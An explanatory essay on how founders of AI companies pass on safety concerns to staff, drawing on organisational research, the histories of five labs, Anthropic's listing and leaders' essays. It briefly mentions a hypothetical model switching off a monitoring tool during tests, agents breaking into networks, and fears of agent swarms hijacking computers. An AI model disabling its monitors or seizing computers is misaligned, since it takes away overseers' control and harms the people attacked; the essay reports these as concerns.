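In about 44 per cent of firms, the chief executive's blueprint matched the founder's on all three dimensions. Firms where a founder was still chief executive had changed less. Of these, 57 per cent had changed nothing and 12 per cent had changed two or more dimensions, compared with 23 per cent and 40 per cent of firms whose chief executive was not a founder. The commitment and bureaucracy blueprints lasted best, and no firm founded on commitment had become a bureaucracy, although the turnover analysis included only twelve commitment firms and five bureaucracies.

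Changing the blueprint went with losing staff. Baron and colleagues modelled the square root of annual staff turnover, because a few firms had very high rates. The simplest version of their model, for the 93 firms with complete data, is

√turnover = 2.594 + 0.660 × number of dimensions changed.

Predicted annual turnover is 6.7 per cent (2.594²) for a firm that kept its blueprint and 20.9 per cent (4.574²) for one that changed all three dimensions. (The article understates the difference as 3.92 percentage points because it squares the added term without first adding the constant.) The effect hardly shrank when the researchers controlled for the firm's size, age, industry, funding and changes of chief executive.

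At the sample's average turnover of 13 per cent a year, 57 per cent of an original group of employees remain after four years, but at 26 per cent a year only 30 per cent do. The people who left also seem to have been mostly long-serving, since the share of staff with five or more years' service was about 4.6 percentage points lower for each dimension changed. In an AI company, these would be the people who remember why the founders were worried and could explain it to newcomers.

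Founders described their blueprints years after the event and may have remembered them as more coherent than they were. The researchers could not date the changes in blueprint, so high turnover may sometimes have led to a change rather than followed from it. They called their results suggestive and did not claim that the five types exist outside Silicon Valley. An earlier result supports the founders' recollections, because the blueprints they remembered predicted how many managers and administrators their firms later had, while the current chief executive's blueprint did not. SPEC's questions covered hiring and control but never danger. Its results are evidence that founders' assumptions can outlast the start-up years, but they don't show whether concern about a product's hazards lasts as well.

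### Who applies, who gets in and who stays

A founder cannot personally teach several thousand people, but a company's reputation affects who applies. Benjamin Schneider, an organisational psychologist, described this in 1987 as a cycle of attraction, selection and attrition. People apply to organisations that seem to suit them, organisations hire those who resemble their current members, and those who turn out not to fit leave. Jackson and Chung (2008), in *The People Make the Place Complicated*, quote his view that people's attributes are "the fundamental determinants of organizational behavior". Founders start the cycle by choosing the first goals and the first staff.

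Small preferences can compound as people decide whether to apply, whom to hire and whether to stay. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 of the 1,000 engineers a company might hire worry seriously about AI risk. The founders are known for the same worry, so 40 of the 200 apply, compared with 80 of the other 800. Interviewers like candidates who share their concern and hire 20 from each group. After three years, 15 of the worried engineers remain and 10 of the others. Worried engineers were a fifth of those available but are now three-fifths of the staff, although the company never had a rule about hiring them. The effect can also reverse if the company becomes known for fast launches instead, because worried engineers will then apply less often and leave sooner.

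Tests of Schneider's theory have produced weaker results than this example would suggest. *Do People Make the Place?* compared people who had to choose between job offers from two organisations. The two groups differed in their need for achievement, but in none of the other needs measured. *Reframing Turnover/Personality Research in the Context of the Attraction-Selection-Attrition Hypothesis* examined attrition, the last step, and found no relationship between how alike people's personalities were and whether they left. Both studies concerned personality, however. Someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe plausibly has a more direct reason to prefer one AI company over another than someone who is merely sociable or ambitious, but neither study tested this.

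Schneider's cycle also affects companies whose founders fear AI, because people who think nobody should build very powerful AI are unlikely to apply to any of them. Even the most worried company will therefore fill with people who consider building it justified, and few of their colleagues will question that belief. In Schein's account, a belief can turn into an underlying assumption under these conditions.

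### Five founding histories

SPEC's researchers did not interview the founders of AI companies, but public statements and documents allow a rough comparison of five of them. Most of the evidence is what founders chose to say, often to people they hoped to recruit.

Founders of four of the five companies called AI itself a danger. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said in a 2011 interview that he ranked AI first among the century's risks. OpenAI warned in its December 2015 launch announcement that human-level AI could do great damage if people built or used it wrongly. Its 2018 Charter added the fear of a race in which developers had no time for adequate precautions. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and Dario Amodei has since said they shared the beliefs that models would keep improving with more computing power and that scale alone would not make them safe. When Elon Musk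 launched xAI in July 2023, he said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that a pause was unrealistic. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek in Hangzhou, instead spoke in his early interviews mainly about curiosity and about China's habit of following other countries' inventions.

The founders hired fairly similar people first. DeepMind brought together machine-learning researchers and neuroscientists. OpenAI began with a small group of researchers and engineers, and Amodei joined in 2016 to work on safety. Musk recruited eleven co-founders for xAI, many of them from DeepMind, Google and OpenAI. At DeepSeek, Liang preferred recent graduates of Chinese universities and said he valued ability over experience. These choices resemble SPEC's star blueprint, in which a firm picks people for their potential and trusts them to manage their own work. Anthropic's founders had already worked together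 and left as a group, which is closer to the commitment blueprint.

The founders' written commitments differed much more. OpenAI promised in its Charter that if a safety-conscious project came close to human-level AI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in 2014 on terms that included an ethics board and a ban on military use. Anthropic's founders wrote a public purpose into the company's incorporation papers. Musk registered xAI as a benefit corporation, a legal form that lets a company weigh public benefit against profit, but xAI later gave up that status. DeepSeek published the weights and technical details of its models, but at its founding it had no well-known counterpart to OpenAI's Charter.

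The founders' power to keep such promises also varied. At OpenAI, a non-profit board could overrule the chief executive, and in November 2023 it tried to. Google could overrule DeepMind's founders from the day it bought the company, and they reportedly spent years negotiating for more legal independence without success. The sale also made DeepMind's promises depend on Google's policy, which could change. In 2025 Google dropped its own public pledge not to develop AI for weapons. At xAI and DeepSeek, nobody inside the company has had the power to overrule the founder. At Anthropic, seven people share the decisive vote, and four of them can settle any ordinary matter, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*.

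### OpenAI's change from laboratory to product company

OpenAI began as a non-profit laboratory, added a profit-making arm in 2019 to raise money, and released ChatGPT in November 2022. A year later the company had about 770 employees. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer, described its later growth in calv.info's *Reflections on OpenAI*, which Willison (2025) recommended for its detail about the company's internal culture. When French-Owen joined in May 2024, OpenAI had just over 1,000 people. A year later it had more than 3,000, and he had been there longer than 70 per cent of them.

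Some of the laboratory's habits had survived. When he asked about the research plan for the next quarter, colleagues told him none existed, though the company later introduced one. His team lead told him to think of each researcher as a "mini-executive". Small groups started projects without asking permission, a habit that suited rapid product launches as well as open-ended research. Three or four prototypes of Codex, the company's coding agent, were in circulation before OpenAI decided to launch one, and about 17 people then built the product in seven weeks.

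This habit helps safety work because a researcher who suspects a hazard can start investigating it without waiting for a budget. But French-Owen also noticed that people were unlikely to work on problems they considered boring or solved, and much safety work consists of running the same dull test on every new version.

The founding purpose had survived less evenly. French-Owen wrote that the longer people had been at OpenAI, the more they saw it as a research laboratory or a "non-profit for good". The staff had tripled in a year, so at most a third had joined before him. He found more safety work than critics had led him to expect, but most of it concerned practical risks such as abuse, self-harm and help with biological weapons. Fewer people worked on the risk that an AI would seek power or rapidly improve itself, which is closer to what the founders had warned about in 2015. A company with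 hundreds of millions of users faces the practical risks every day, so this shift may be a reasonable response as well as a fading of the old concern.

He was only one engineer, working on the product side, and he left without a quarrel after a little over a year. He also stressed that teams differed greatly and that everyone he met was trying to do the right thing. A safety researcher who joined in 2018 might have described the company very differently. The incidents of 2026 have since given staff more reason to think about AI systems that act on their own.

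### Capital, competition and Anthropic's listing

Growth dilutes the culture founders establish, but the need for capital can override it even where the staff have not changed. Interconnects' *AI Safety Culture Confronts Capitalism*, a commentary from autumn 2024, argued that leading laboratories were starting to treat safety testing much as large technology companies do because they had to pay for their next models, "not because the culture has changed". OpenAI was then raising another $7 billion at a valuation of $150 billion. The commentary estimated that developers would need about $100 billion, which it argued only a company that was already rich or looked normal to investors could find. On this account, OpenAI could keep its promise of a fifth of its computing power to safety research while it was small, but not as the stakes rose.

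The same commentary predicted that Anthropic would face this tension too. Its founders had repeatedly said they did not want to feed an arms race, yet by 2024 many people thought it had the strongest publicly available model. Its revenue grew from $41 million in 2023 to $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Mint's figure of $6.6 million in revenue per employee over twelve months implies that the company had at least 5,000 staff.

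Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, is dated 26 October, and the shares began trading on 19 November. The Tech Portal reported that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion from the offering, and a total of $107.3 billion including a private sale to AMD, Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies. That was more than the $100 billion Interconnects had thought necessary, and the seven founders still kept a majority of the votes.

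Votes do not remove every pressure, however. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within a year. It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so it could meet the first year's bills even after a costly delay. A long pause would be harder to afford. Mowshowitz took the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow its development alone, and that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI. He also thought the company wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding "as much as possible like a normal company". A prospectus is written to persuade investors and satisfy lawyers, so it is weak evidence of what staff tell one another, though new employees will read it too.

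A listing also changes what staff have at stake. Anthropic's employees could sell up to 10 per cent of their holdings from the first day, and most existing holders must keep the rest for up to 180 days. If an evaluator asks for a week's delay during that period, the delay may reduce her colleagues' savings and her own. Later, the money may make it easier for her to object or resign, if she no longer needs her salary.

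SPEC's founders worried mainly about motivation. One, who ran a company making biotechnology instruments, said everyone had worked towards the listing for six years, and he was unsure what would drive them once they could sell their shares. Baron and colleagues found that turnover fell the longer a firm had been public, possibly because employees were waiting for stock options to mature. That would keep experienced people at the firm whether or not they still cared about its original purpose.

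### When a founder leaves

The best evidence suggests that a founder's departure matters more as a company grows. *The Evolving Impact of Founders on Startup Employee Retention*, a working paper in a US Census Bureau series, used records that match employees to employers. It focused particularly on founders who died prematurely, because an early death is usually unrelated to how the business is doing, whereas a founder who resigns may be leaving a company in trouble. Founder departures significantly increased staff turnover, and the effect was stronger in older and larger start-ups and among employees who had worked with the founder for longer.

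SPEC researchers Hannan, Baron and colleagues (2006) argued in *Organizational identities and the hazard of change* that changing the founder's blueprint destabilises a young firm more than losing the founder, because the blueprint is more closely tied to the firm's identity. Hsu, Baron and colleagues reported in *When (Organizational) Change Hurts* that firms that changed the blueprint were three times as likely to fail. If the same holds for AI companies, a successor who keeps the founder's ways of hiring and organising could preserve much of the imprint. Google DeepMind may provide a test, since Hassabis's successor, Kavukcuoglu, was one of DeepMind's early researchers.

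The threefold figure does not prove that changing a blueprint causes firms to fail. Hannan himself told Stanford Graduate School of Business that companies often change how they manage employees to cut costs, and a company that urgently needs to cut costs may already be failing. *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance*, by Ewens and Marx, shows how misleading such comparisons can be. In a simple comparison, start-ups whose investors had replaced a founder did worse. But when Ewens and Marx used changes in 14 American states' laws on non-compete agreements, which affected how easily investors could find an outside executive, they found that replacing the founder improved performance. Performance here means business success, however, and if a founder keeps delaying launches, investors might prefer a replacement who launches products sooner.

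### Doubts about relying on founders

Founders have an interest in sounding worried, because it helps them recruit idealistic researchers and makes their product seem powerful. The L.A. Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) noted that "Company Purpose" occurs 42 times in Anthropic's prospectus. Anthropic also says there that it cannot assure investors that it will achieve that purpose. The company declined to comment, citing the rules on what companies may say before a listing. The prospectus's many warnings about risk are not much evidence of sincerity either. Jay Ritter, an expert on listings at the University of Florida, said in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks.

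The founders risked more by leaving OpenAI for an uncertain start-up in 2021 than by writing a prospectus, though the move has since paid extremely well. Each planned to sell about $250 million of shares in the listing, according to Mint, and all have made non-binding pledges to give away 80 per cent of their shares eventually. If Schneider is right, even a founder who only pretends to worry will attract people who really do, and they may later hold the company to what it said. Their influence depends on whether anyone with power has to listen to them.

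A second doubt is that people who feared AI founded DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and these companies now race one another. In March 2023, Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause and also incorporated xAI. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors "to fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that capability could outpace safety. Founders usually answer that others would build the technology anyway, and that it is better to have cautious people at the front. This argument depends on how fast the field would have moved without them, which nobody can observe. It also justifies every new entrant equally well, so it can never give a worried founder a reason to stay out. Interconnects suggested that researchers who want safer AI might do more good by staying in an established company, even with less influence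 there.

Finally, a norm that rests on a founder can fail when the founder changes their mind. Staff may take this especially badly. In the SPEC data, turnover after a change of blueprint was highest where the first chief executive was still in charge, although the result fell just short of statistical significance. Baron and colleagues suggested that a founder who stays on reminds everyone how far the company has strayed from its original model.

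Anthropic's arrangement spreads this risk over seven people. If each had a one-in-five chance of losing interest in safety over the next decade, independently of the others, the chance of at least four doing so would be about 3 per cent. But their decisions may not be independent, because they chose one another, have worked together for years and face the same competitors and bills. If they all changed their minds together, the chance would be one in five. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as giving the founders and employees together the power to overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and expects the trust to run the company only after enough founders have left.

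## How leaders make staff aware of benefits and risks

Founders who still worry about AI have to pass on both that worry and the reasons for building AI at all to staff who joined years later. They can write essays and memos, speak at company meetings, train recruits, show staff what a model can do, rehearse emergencies, review incidents and ask staff what they think. Most of the evidence on whether these methods change how people work comes from factories, hospitals and the armed forces.

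### Essays, memos and company meetings

In an essay or memo, a leader can explain in full what the company hopes to achieve, what could go wrong, and what they would give up to prevent it. Staff can then quote it to their managers. For example, an evaluator who sees a model switch off a monitoring tool in three of forty test runs could quote the chief executive's memo in her request for a week's delay. A specific statement such as "I would rather lose a week than launch with behaviour we can't explain" might help her more than "Safety comes first".

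Leaders also write for investors and governments, so staff may dismiss a public essay as publicity. Informal messages can be read long after they were written, when they may no longer reflect a leader's views. According to Mint, a Wall Street Journal profile reported that Dario Amodei, while still at OpenAI, suggested immersive video games as a remedy for political unrest over lost jobs in widely circulated Slack messages. The profile did not establish whether he still supports the idea.

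*Appealing to Fear* (2015), a meta-analysis of 127 papers, found that frightening messages moderately changed people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour, and worked better when they included steps people could take. Many of the messages concerned the reader's own health, so they may work less well for a hazard that affects strangers. Still, leaders who write to staff about catastrophic risks should probably tell them whom to call about an odd test result.

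At an all-hands meeting, staff also learn what their colleagues have heard. If the chief executive says that a week's delay is acceptable, an evaluator knows that her team lead heard it too, and can rely on it when they disagree. Staff learn much less if leaders choose the questions in advance or speak guardedly for fear of leaks. There is little public evidence about the effects of these meetings. Sam Altman said in September 2026 that pacing AI development had been a major subject of discussion at OpenAI for weeks, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. His statement does not show whether these discussions changed how anyone there worked.

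### Onboarding and training

New recruits learn a company's official view of its risks in their first weeks, often before they have seen safety conflict with a deadline. Amodei involves people even before they join. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he described asking candidates who accept a job because of one of Anthropic's responsible practices to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He wrote that those companies almost always became more interested in the practice after a few candidates did this.

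This also teaches the recruit that the practice is something to be proud of. But in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz worried that candidates may cite safety practices to seem a good cultural fit, which would give other companies a false impression of what attracts people. Anthropic could get the same false impression of its own staff.

Training can also become an online course that people click through. In 2012, Lynda Robson and colleagues reviewed 22 randomised trials of workplace safety training and found strong evidence that it changed workers' behaviour, but not enough evidence that it reduced injuries or illness. An earlier review of 95 studies by Michael Burke and colleagues found that training worked better the more actively people took part. A newcomer at an AI company might therefore practise with a real result from the past, deciding whom to tell and what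 to write while a colleague plays an impatient product manager.

### Demonstrations and scenario exercises

Staff learn about a risk more vividly by watching a model do something dangerous in a sealed test environment than by reading a risk register. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, describes a related experience from mid-2023, when he and a colleague saw the first results suggesting that they could scale up the training of reasoning models. They spent the night at the office trying to take in that they would see machines smarter than themselves, and wondering how to alert people.

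Live demonstrations can easily miss rare behaviour. If the evaluator's model misbehaves in 7.5 per cent of runs and she shows her colleagues ten live runs, they have a 46 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. She would do better to show a recording of one bad run and state how many runs it took to get it. Colleagues may also dismiss the set-up as artificial, or admire the model's ingenuity. Amodei's account suggests that a real incident can persuade a leader. He named the Hugging Face break-in as one of two things that convinced him the industry should slow down, though he was already worried about AI.

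In a scenario exercise, staff act out a possible future, which can be drawn from a written scenario. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, told Lawfare that it describes one concrete future in about 50 pages, eventually month by month, with accompanying statistics. A talk can convey some of the same information. In *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, the speaker explained how growing computing power and better algorithms had both driven progress. But an exercise also makes staff practise decisions. If they have to decide overnight whether to stop a training run, for example, they may discover that nobody present has the authority.

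In a 1989 experiment, Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington found that people gave longer and more concrete explanations of an event when told that it had definitely happened than when told that it might. This is a reason to begin an exercise with "our agent has broken into a customer's network", although longer explanations are not always more accurate. Detail also makes a story seem more likely than it is. A scenario with ten steps, each 80 per cent likely given the ones before it, has about an 11 per cent chance of happening in full.

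### Incident reviews and staff surveys

In a blameless review, staff reconstruct a failure and ask why each action seemed sensible at the time, without seeking to punish anyone. After the June 2026 alert at OpenAI, for example, reviewers could ask what the on-call staff saw on their screens, how disruptive they thought a halt would be, and whom they would have had to wake. Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli combined 46 samples in 2013 and found that debriefs improved performance by about 25 per cent on average. Many of the groups studied repeated similar tasks, such as military or medical simulations, so they could apply the lesson almost immediately.

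A review achieves little if nobody checks that the promised fix was made, and calling it "blameless" can become an excuse for not examining the role of the executive who set the deadline. Reviews also examine problems only after they happen. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reported that David Robinson, who left OpenAI in 2026 after more than three years, accused the company of fixing problems only once they emerge. He wanted the industry to learn from nuclear engineering and aviation. OpenAI had answered similar complaints by saying that it invests heavily in security. One remedy is to review other companies' accidents as well. Amodei urged every frontier AI company to act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it.

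Leaders can use an internal survey to ask staff how likely they think a serious failure is and whether they expect management to support a delay. If leaders publish the results, an engineer who thought she was alone in worrying may find that many of her colleagues agree with her. If they don't, staff will probably answer the next survey less carefully. A questionnaire alone may change little, since the gains in Zohar's experiments came when supervisors received workers' answers as feedback.

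Surveys can also correct for some staff being more vocal than others. According to Mint's summary, a November 2026 Axios report drew on more than two dozen sources who described divisions over whether to keep developing the most advanced models. Several workers at leading AI companies doubted that management took safety seriously. People who talk to reporters are not a random sample, so 5 per cent of staff or half of them could share these doubts, and the companies could easily find out which by running a survey.

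### Amodei's essays from 2024 to 2026

Amodei's emphasis changed across his essays. In October 2024 he published *Machines of Loving Grace*, about what AI could do for health, poverty and peace if people had dealt with its risks. *Article analysis* quotes him as saying that most people underestimated both how radical the benefits could be and how bad the risks could be. In a passage quoted in EDRM's *Dario Amodei’s Essay on AI, ‘Machines of Loving Grace’*, he explains that he wrote about the benefits because fear motivates people but is not enough, and "we need hope as well".

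In January 2026 Amodei turned to the risks in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He wrote that humanity would soon receive "almost unimaginable power" and that it was unclear whether its institutions were mature enough to use it (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). He thought AI might be only one or two years from building its successors on its own. Reviewers disagreed about the essay's purpose. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, valued its remedies more than its warnings, while Quartz thought it also read as a positioning statement for Anthropic. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, found it entirely consistent with what Amodei had said before.

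In June, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* that takes a whole day to say hello, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow how fast they improve their models. He was worried about the Hugging Face incident, and also that AI had begun to speed up its own development. He feared that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

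He also explained why he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023. The models of that time could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree, so studying their risks would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. By 2026, he thought researchers could learn a great deal from existing models, and an extra year or two would be valuable. A critic could reply that researchers might have used the three years in between to build the monitoring tools and outside institutions that the industry lacked in 2026.

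Amodei changed his mind about what speed was safe, but his estimate of the benefits hardly seems to have changed. He began the September essay with his father's death from a disease that became curable a few years later, and predicted cures for most major diseases within five to ten years. In November he still rejected stopping development, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and because he believed it could be built safely.

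Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators access like that of employees, and by November it had started working with the evaluators. An Anthropic researcher with an odd test result could therefore expect someone from outside to see it. Amodei's general call to slow down was harder for staff to apply, because he wrote that pacing did not mean halting training.

### Altman and Pachocki

Altman has also stressed both the benefits and the risks of AI at different times. In 2023 he signed a one-sentence statement that called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) he wrote mainly about abundance and scientific progress. In September 2026 he endorsed Amodei's call to pace frontier AI development and promised that OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest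 Test*, when President Trump refused to slow down, Altman indirectly suggested that a deal could win Trump a Nobel Peace Prize.

Pachocki gave more technical reasons. He wrote in September that no laboratory had solved alignment (getting AI to act in line with human values) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer". He argued that developers grow AI more than they design it, and that their largest training runs are experiments that sometimes have surprising results. He also said that OpenAI's main method of checking on its models, reading the reasoning they write out before they answer, was becoming less reliable.

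Pachocki thought the best argument for quickly training much smarter models was the need to defend against other people's AI, though he did not think this excused recklessness. He also hoped for new therapies and material abundance, but considered the next few years more urgent.

Constantin (2026) noted in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* that, on the day Pachocki published this, OpenAI reported that its agents were doing 3.1 workdays for every human workday. Fortune (2026) added that experiments per researcher had reached their highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. OpenAI's staff thus received a call for caution and a report of record speed on the same Sunday. Pachocki acknowledged the tension. OpenAI was steering its research towards self-improving AI because he saw no other way to stay at the frontier, but he did not think greatly accelerating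 this research was right for the field as a whole.

In November Pachocki proposed using perplexity to make the warning more concrete. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Its logarithm is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* reported values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began solving open mathematics problems. If these are natural logarithms, the models typically gave the right token a probability of 37, 40 and 47 per cent. Pachocki expected more new abilities to appear at around 50 per cent, but did not know which. He wanted developers to agree on a limit and not cross it until they could monitor their models better.

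Altman called the post the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. But Pachocki set no first limit or date, and Microsoft's head of AI objected that different companies' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Mowshowitz pointed out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the score also leaves out whatever a model gains in later training. An engineer can track the score, but she would need an agreed limit to know in advance which result would stop the next training run.

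### Huang and Zuckerberg

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, called Amodei's concerns a "distraction". If a laboratory's experiments have become unsafe, he said, "we have to shut the labs down", and he pointed out that companies already face civil and criminal liability for rogue agents. On this view, the law should act only against dangerous laboratories. He had also argued in 2025 that people who want safe AI should develop it in the open.

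Nvidia sells most of the chips that a slowdown would leave unsold, but that does not make Huang wrong. Liability is a greater difficulty, because it works best when the company that causes the harm can pay for it, and no company could pay for a catastrophe. Somebody also has to find out that a laboratory is unsafe before anyone can shut it down, which is the outside evaluators' job.

Mark Zuckerberg said in 2025 that Meta might misspend a couple of hundred billion dollars by building too fast, but that he considered building too slowly the greater risk. A year earlier, he had argued that openly released models are safer because more people can inspect them, and that they keep power from concentrating in a few companies. In his 2025 letter *Personal Superintelligence*, he promised people an AI that would help them pursue their own goals. He also acknowledged new safety concerns and said Meta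 would have to be careful about which models it released openly, because nobody can recall a model that others have downloaded. He made these statements before the incidents of 2026, so they are not a reply to Amodei's September argument.

### Surveys on senior leaders' involvement

MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group surveyed more than 1,000 managers for a 2022 report on responsible AI. About 84 per cent thought it should be a top management priority, but only 56 per cent said it was one at their company. Their 2023 survey covered 1,240 people at organisations with revenue of at least $100 million. Organisations whose chief executives took part in responsible-AI hiring, product discussions or target-setting reported 58 per cent more business benefits from their responsible-AI work, and were more likely to say they put time and money into it.

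In McKinsey's survey of 1,491 people in July 2024, 28 per cent of those whose organisations used AI said that the chief executive oversaw its governance, one of the practices most strongly correlated with a reported effect on profit. In its 2025 survey of 1,993 people, respondents from the most successful AI users were three times as likely as others to agree strongly that senior leaders showed commitment to AI, though such commitment need not extend to its safety. These respondents were also more likely to report some harmful consequences, perhaps because their organisations used AI in more places.

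None of these surveys shows that a leader's involvement causes better practice. A company's wealth, for example, could explain both. In a hypothetical survey of 100 rich and 100 poor companies, 80 of the rich companies and 20 of the poor ones have hands-on chief executives. Safety practices are mature at 60 per cent of the rich companies and 20 per cent of the poor ones, whether or not the chief executive is hands-on. The survey would show mature practices at 52 per cent of companies with hands-on chief executives and 28 per cent of the rest, even though the chief executives made no difference.

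The respondents also judged their own organisations, and a manager who admires the chief executive may rate everything else generously. Most of these companies use AI but do not train frontier models. At best, the surveys suggest that companies with involved leaders tend to also have better-funded programmes.

### When awareness misleads

People who understand the risks can still use them to justify going faster. They usually rely on the founders' argument that cautious people should lead AI development, or "better us than them". In 2025, Huang accused Amodei of thinking AI so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei denied ever saying so. He argues instead that other companies copy Anthropic's safety practices, so the overall risk is lower than if Anthropic did not exist. He also concedes that a leading company accelerates the field.

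Whether the argument works depends on the size of these effects. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a careless company would build a dangerous system with a 10 per cent risk of disaster. A careful company enters the race and builds the system first half the time, with a 4 per cent risk when it does. The overall risk falls to 7 per cent. If the careless company copies some of the careful company's practices and cuts its own risk to 8 per cent, the overall risk falls to 6 per cent. But if the careless company copies nothing and the faster race raises both companies' risks by half, the overall risk is 10.5 per cent, which is higher than if the careful company had stayed out.

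Even if "better us than them" justifies founding an AI company, it does not show that a particular launch should go ahead on schedule. A week's delay is unlikely to lose the company its lead, so a manager who gives this argument to an evaluator has not addressed the evaluator's concern. Leaders can limit this misuse by saying in advance what would prove the argument wrong. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible, but he did not say there what evidence would change his mind.

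Repeated warnings can also make staff cynical if leaders don't act on them. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), the critic Dave Karpf remarked that Amodei was very concerned, but not concerned enough to delay Anthropic's listing. Amodei says that the company has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission, and it did admit the evaluators. Staff can check such claims better than outsiders can. If they hear several warnings but see no change to launches, budgets or training runs, they may reasonably treat the next one as marketing. They would learn more from seeing the company give something up, even something small, than from reading another essay.

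A leader with a strong opinion, whether optimistic or pessimistic, can discourage staff from offering different estimates of benefits and risks. In experiments that Leigh Tost, Francesca Gino and Richard Larrick reported in 2013, formal leaders who felt powerful talked more, and their teams communicated less openly and performed worse. Reminding leaders that others had something to contribute largely removed the effect.

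The average of several staff estimates can be much less accurate if everyone hears a leader's guess first. Suppose five staff estimate the chance of a failure, each with a typical error of 10 percentage points. If their errors are independent, the average of their estimates has a typical error of 10/√5, or 4.5 points. If they have all just heard the chief executive's guess and their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the typical error of the average is 10 × √((1 + 4 × 0.6)/5), or 8.2 points, which is not much lower than one person's 10.

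### A plan for a company of fifty people

A small AI company could combine these methods as follows.

| When | Who leads | What happens | Decision it should change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A newcomer's first week, one hour | Chief executive | Describes a launch the company delayed and a warning it overrode, then has the newcomer practise reporting an old test result | Whether the newcomer reports the next odd result |
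| First Monday of the month, 20 minutes | Head of research | Shows everyone a benefit to a customer and the month's worst test result, before mentioning launch dates | Which tests get staff and computing time |
| Ten working days before a launch, half an hour | An evaluator | Collects separate written estimates of a named failure from eight staff, then the chief executive's | Whether the launch date stands |
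| Twice a year, two hours | Head of operations | Rehearses a weekend emergency with twelve staff | Who may stop a system without asking |
| Within five days of an incident, 90 minutes | Someone from another team | Reconstructs the incident with seven colleagues | Which fix to make, by whom and by when |
| Twice a year, 40 minutes | Chief executive | Runs an anonymous survey and answers the results in front of everyone | Which complaint leaders deal with first |
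| January | Chief executive | Writes a memo on benefits and risks, listing what changed because of the last one | The year's budget for testing |

With fifteen newcomers, four launches and six incidents a year, this takes about 450 hours of staff time, or 0.5 per cent of the hours fifty people work in a year. The launch estimates matter most, and the chief executive should write down beforehand how she will act on them. She might commit to delaying a launch by a week if the median estimate of the chance of a serious failure is above 5 per cent. Anyone should be able to call for a second round of estimates when a new result arrives.

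Suppose the evaluator calls for one two days before the launch, and her eight colleagues write down 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 15 and 30 per cent. The median is 7 per cent, so the launch is delayed by a week, even though the chief executive's estimate was 2. The evaluator uses the week for 200 more runs. If the model switched off the monitoring tool in even one run in fifty, the chance of never seeing it in 200 runs would be below 2 per cent, so she will probably learn whether her three runs were a fluke.

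After a year, the chief executive can count how many launches, budgets and fixes turned out differently because of these meetings. If none did, she should change the meetings before writing another memo.

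## How an employee's concern reaches a decision

An evaluator with a worrying test result can take it directly to the chief executive in a company of fifty people, but in a company of several thousand she depends on others to pass it on, and most of them have their own deadlines. Researchers use "voice" to mean speaking up about a problem to someone who could act on it, and "silence" to mean not doing so. James Detert and Ethan Burris, whose definition appears in Psych Safety's *Leadership Behavior and Employee Voice*, stressed that voice is discretionary and may upset an organisation's "power holders". Even a company that can order an evaluator to run tests cannot easily order her to mention a suspicion that only she has.

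### The seven steps

For a concern to change anything, an employee has to notice a problem, judge it worth raising and tell somebody. That person has to pass it on to someone with authority, who has to understand it and act on it. The employee then has to hear what happened.

The evaluator has noticed that her model switched off a monitoring tool in three of forty runs. Many hazards go unnoticed because nobody reads the logs. Next, she has to decide whether to report the result. It may be a fluke, and most of the odd results she has seen before turned out to be harmless. The company will have launched the model by the time she is certain, but her colleagues will stop listening if she reports every oddity.

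Even if she decides that the result matters, she may keep quiet because she is afraid of looking foolish or annoying her team lead, or because she expects that speaking up will change nothing. These two reasons need different remedies, since a promise that nobody will punish her does not help if she thinks nobody will read her report.

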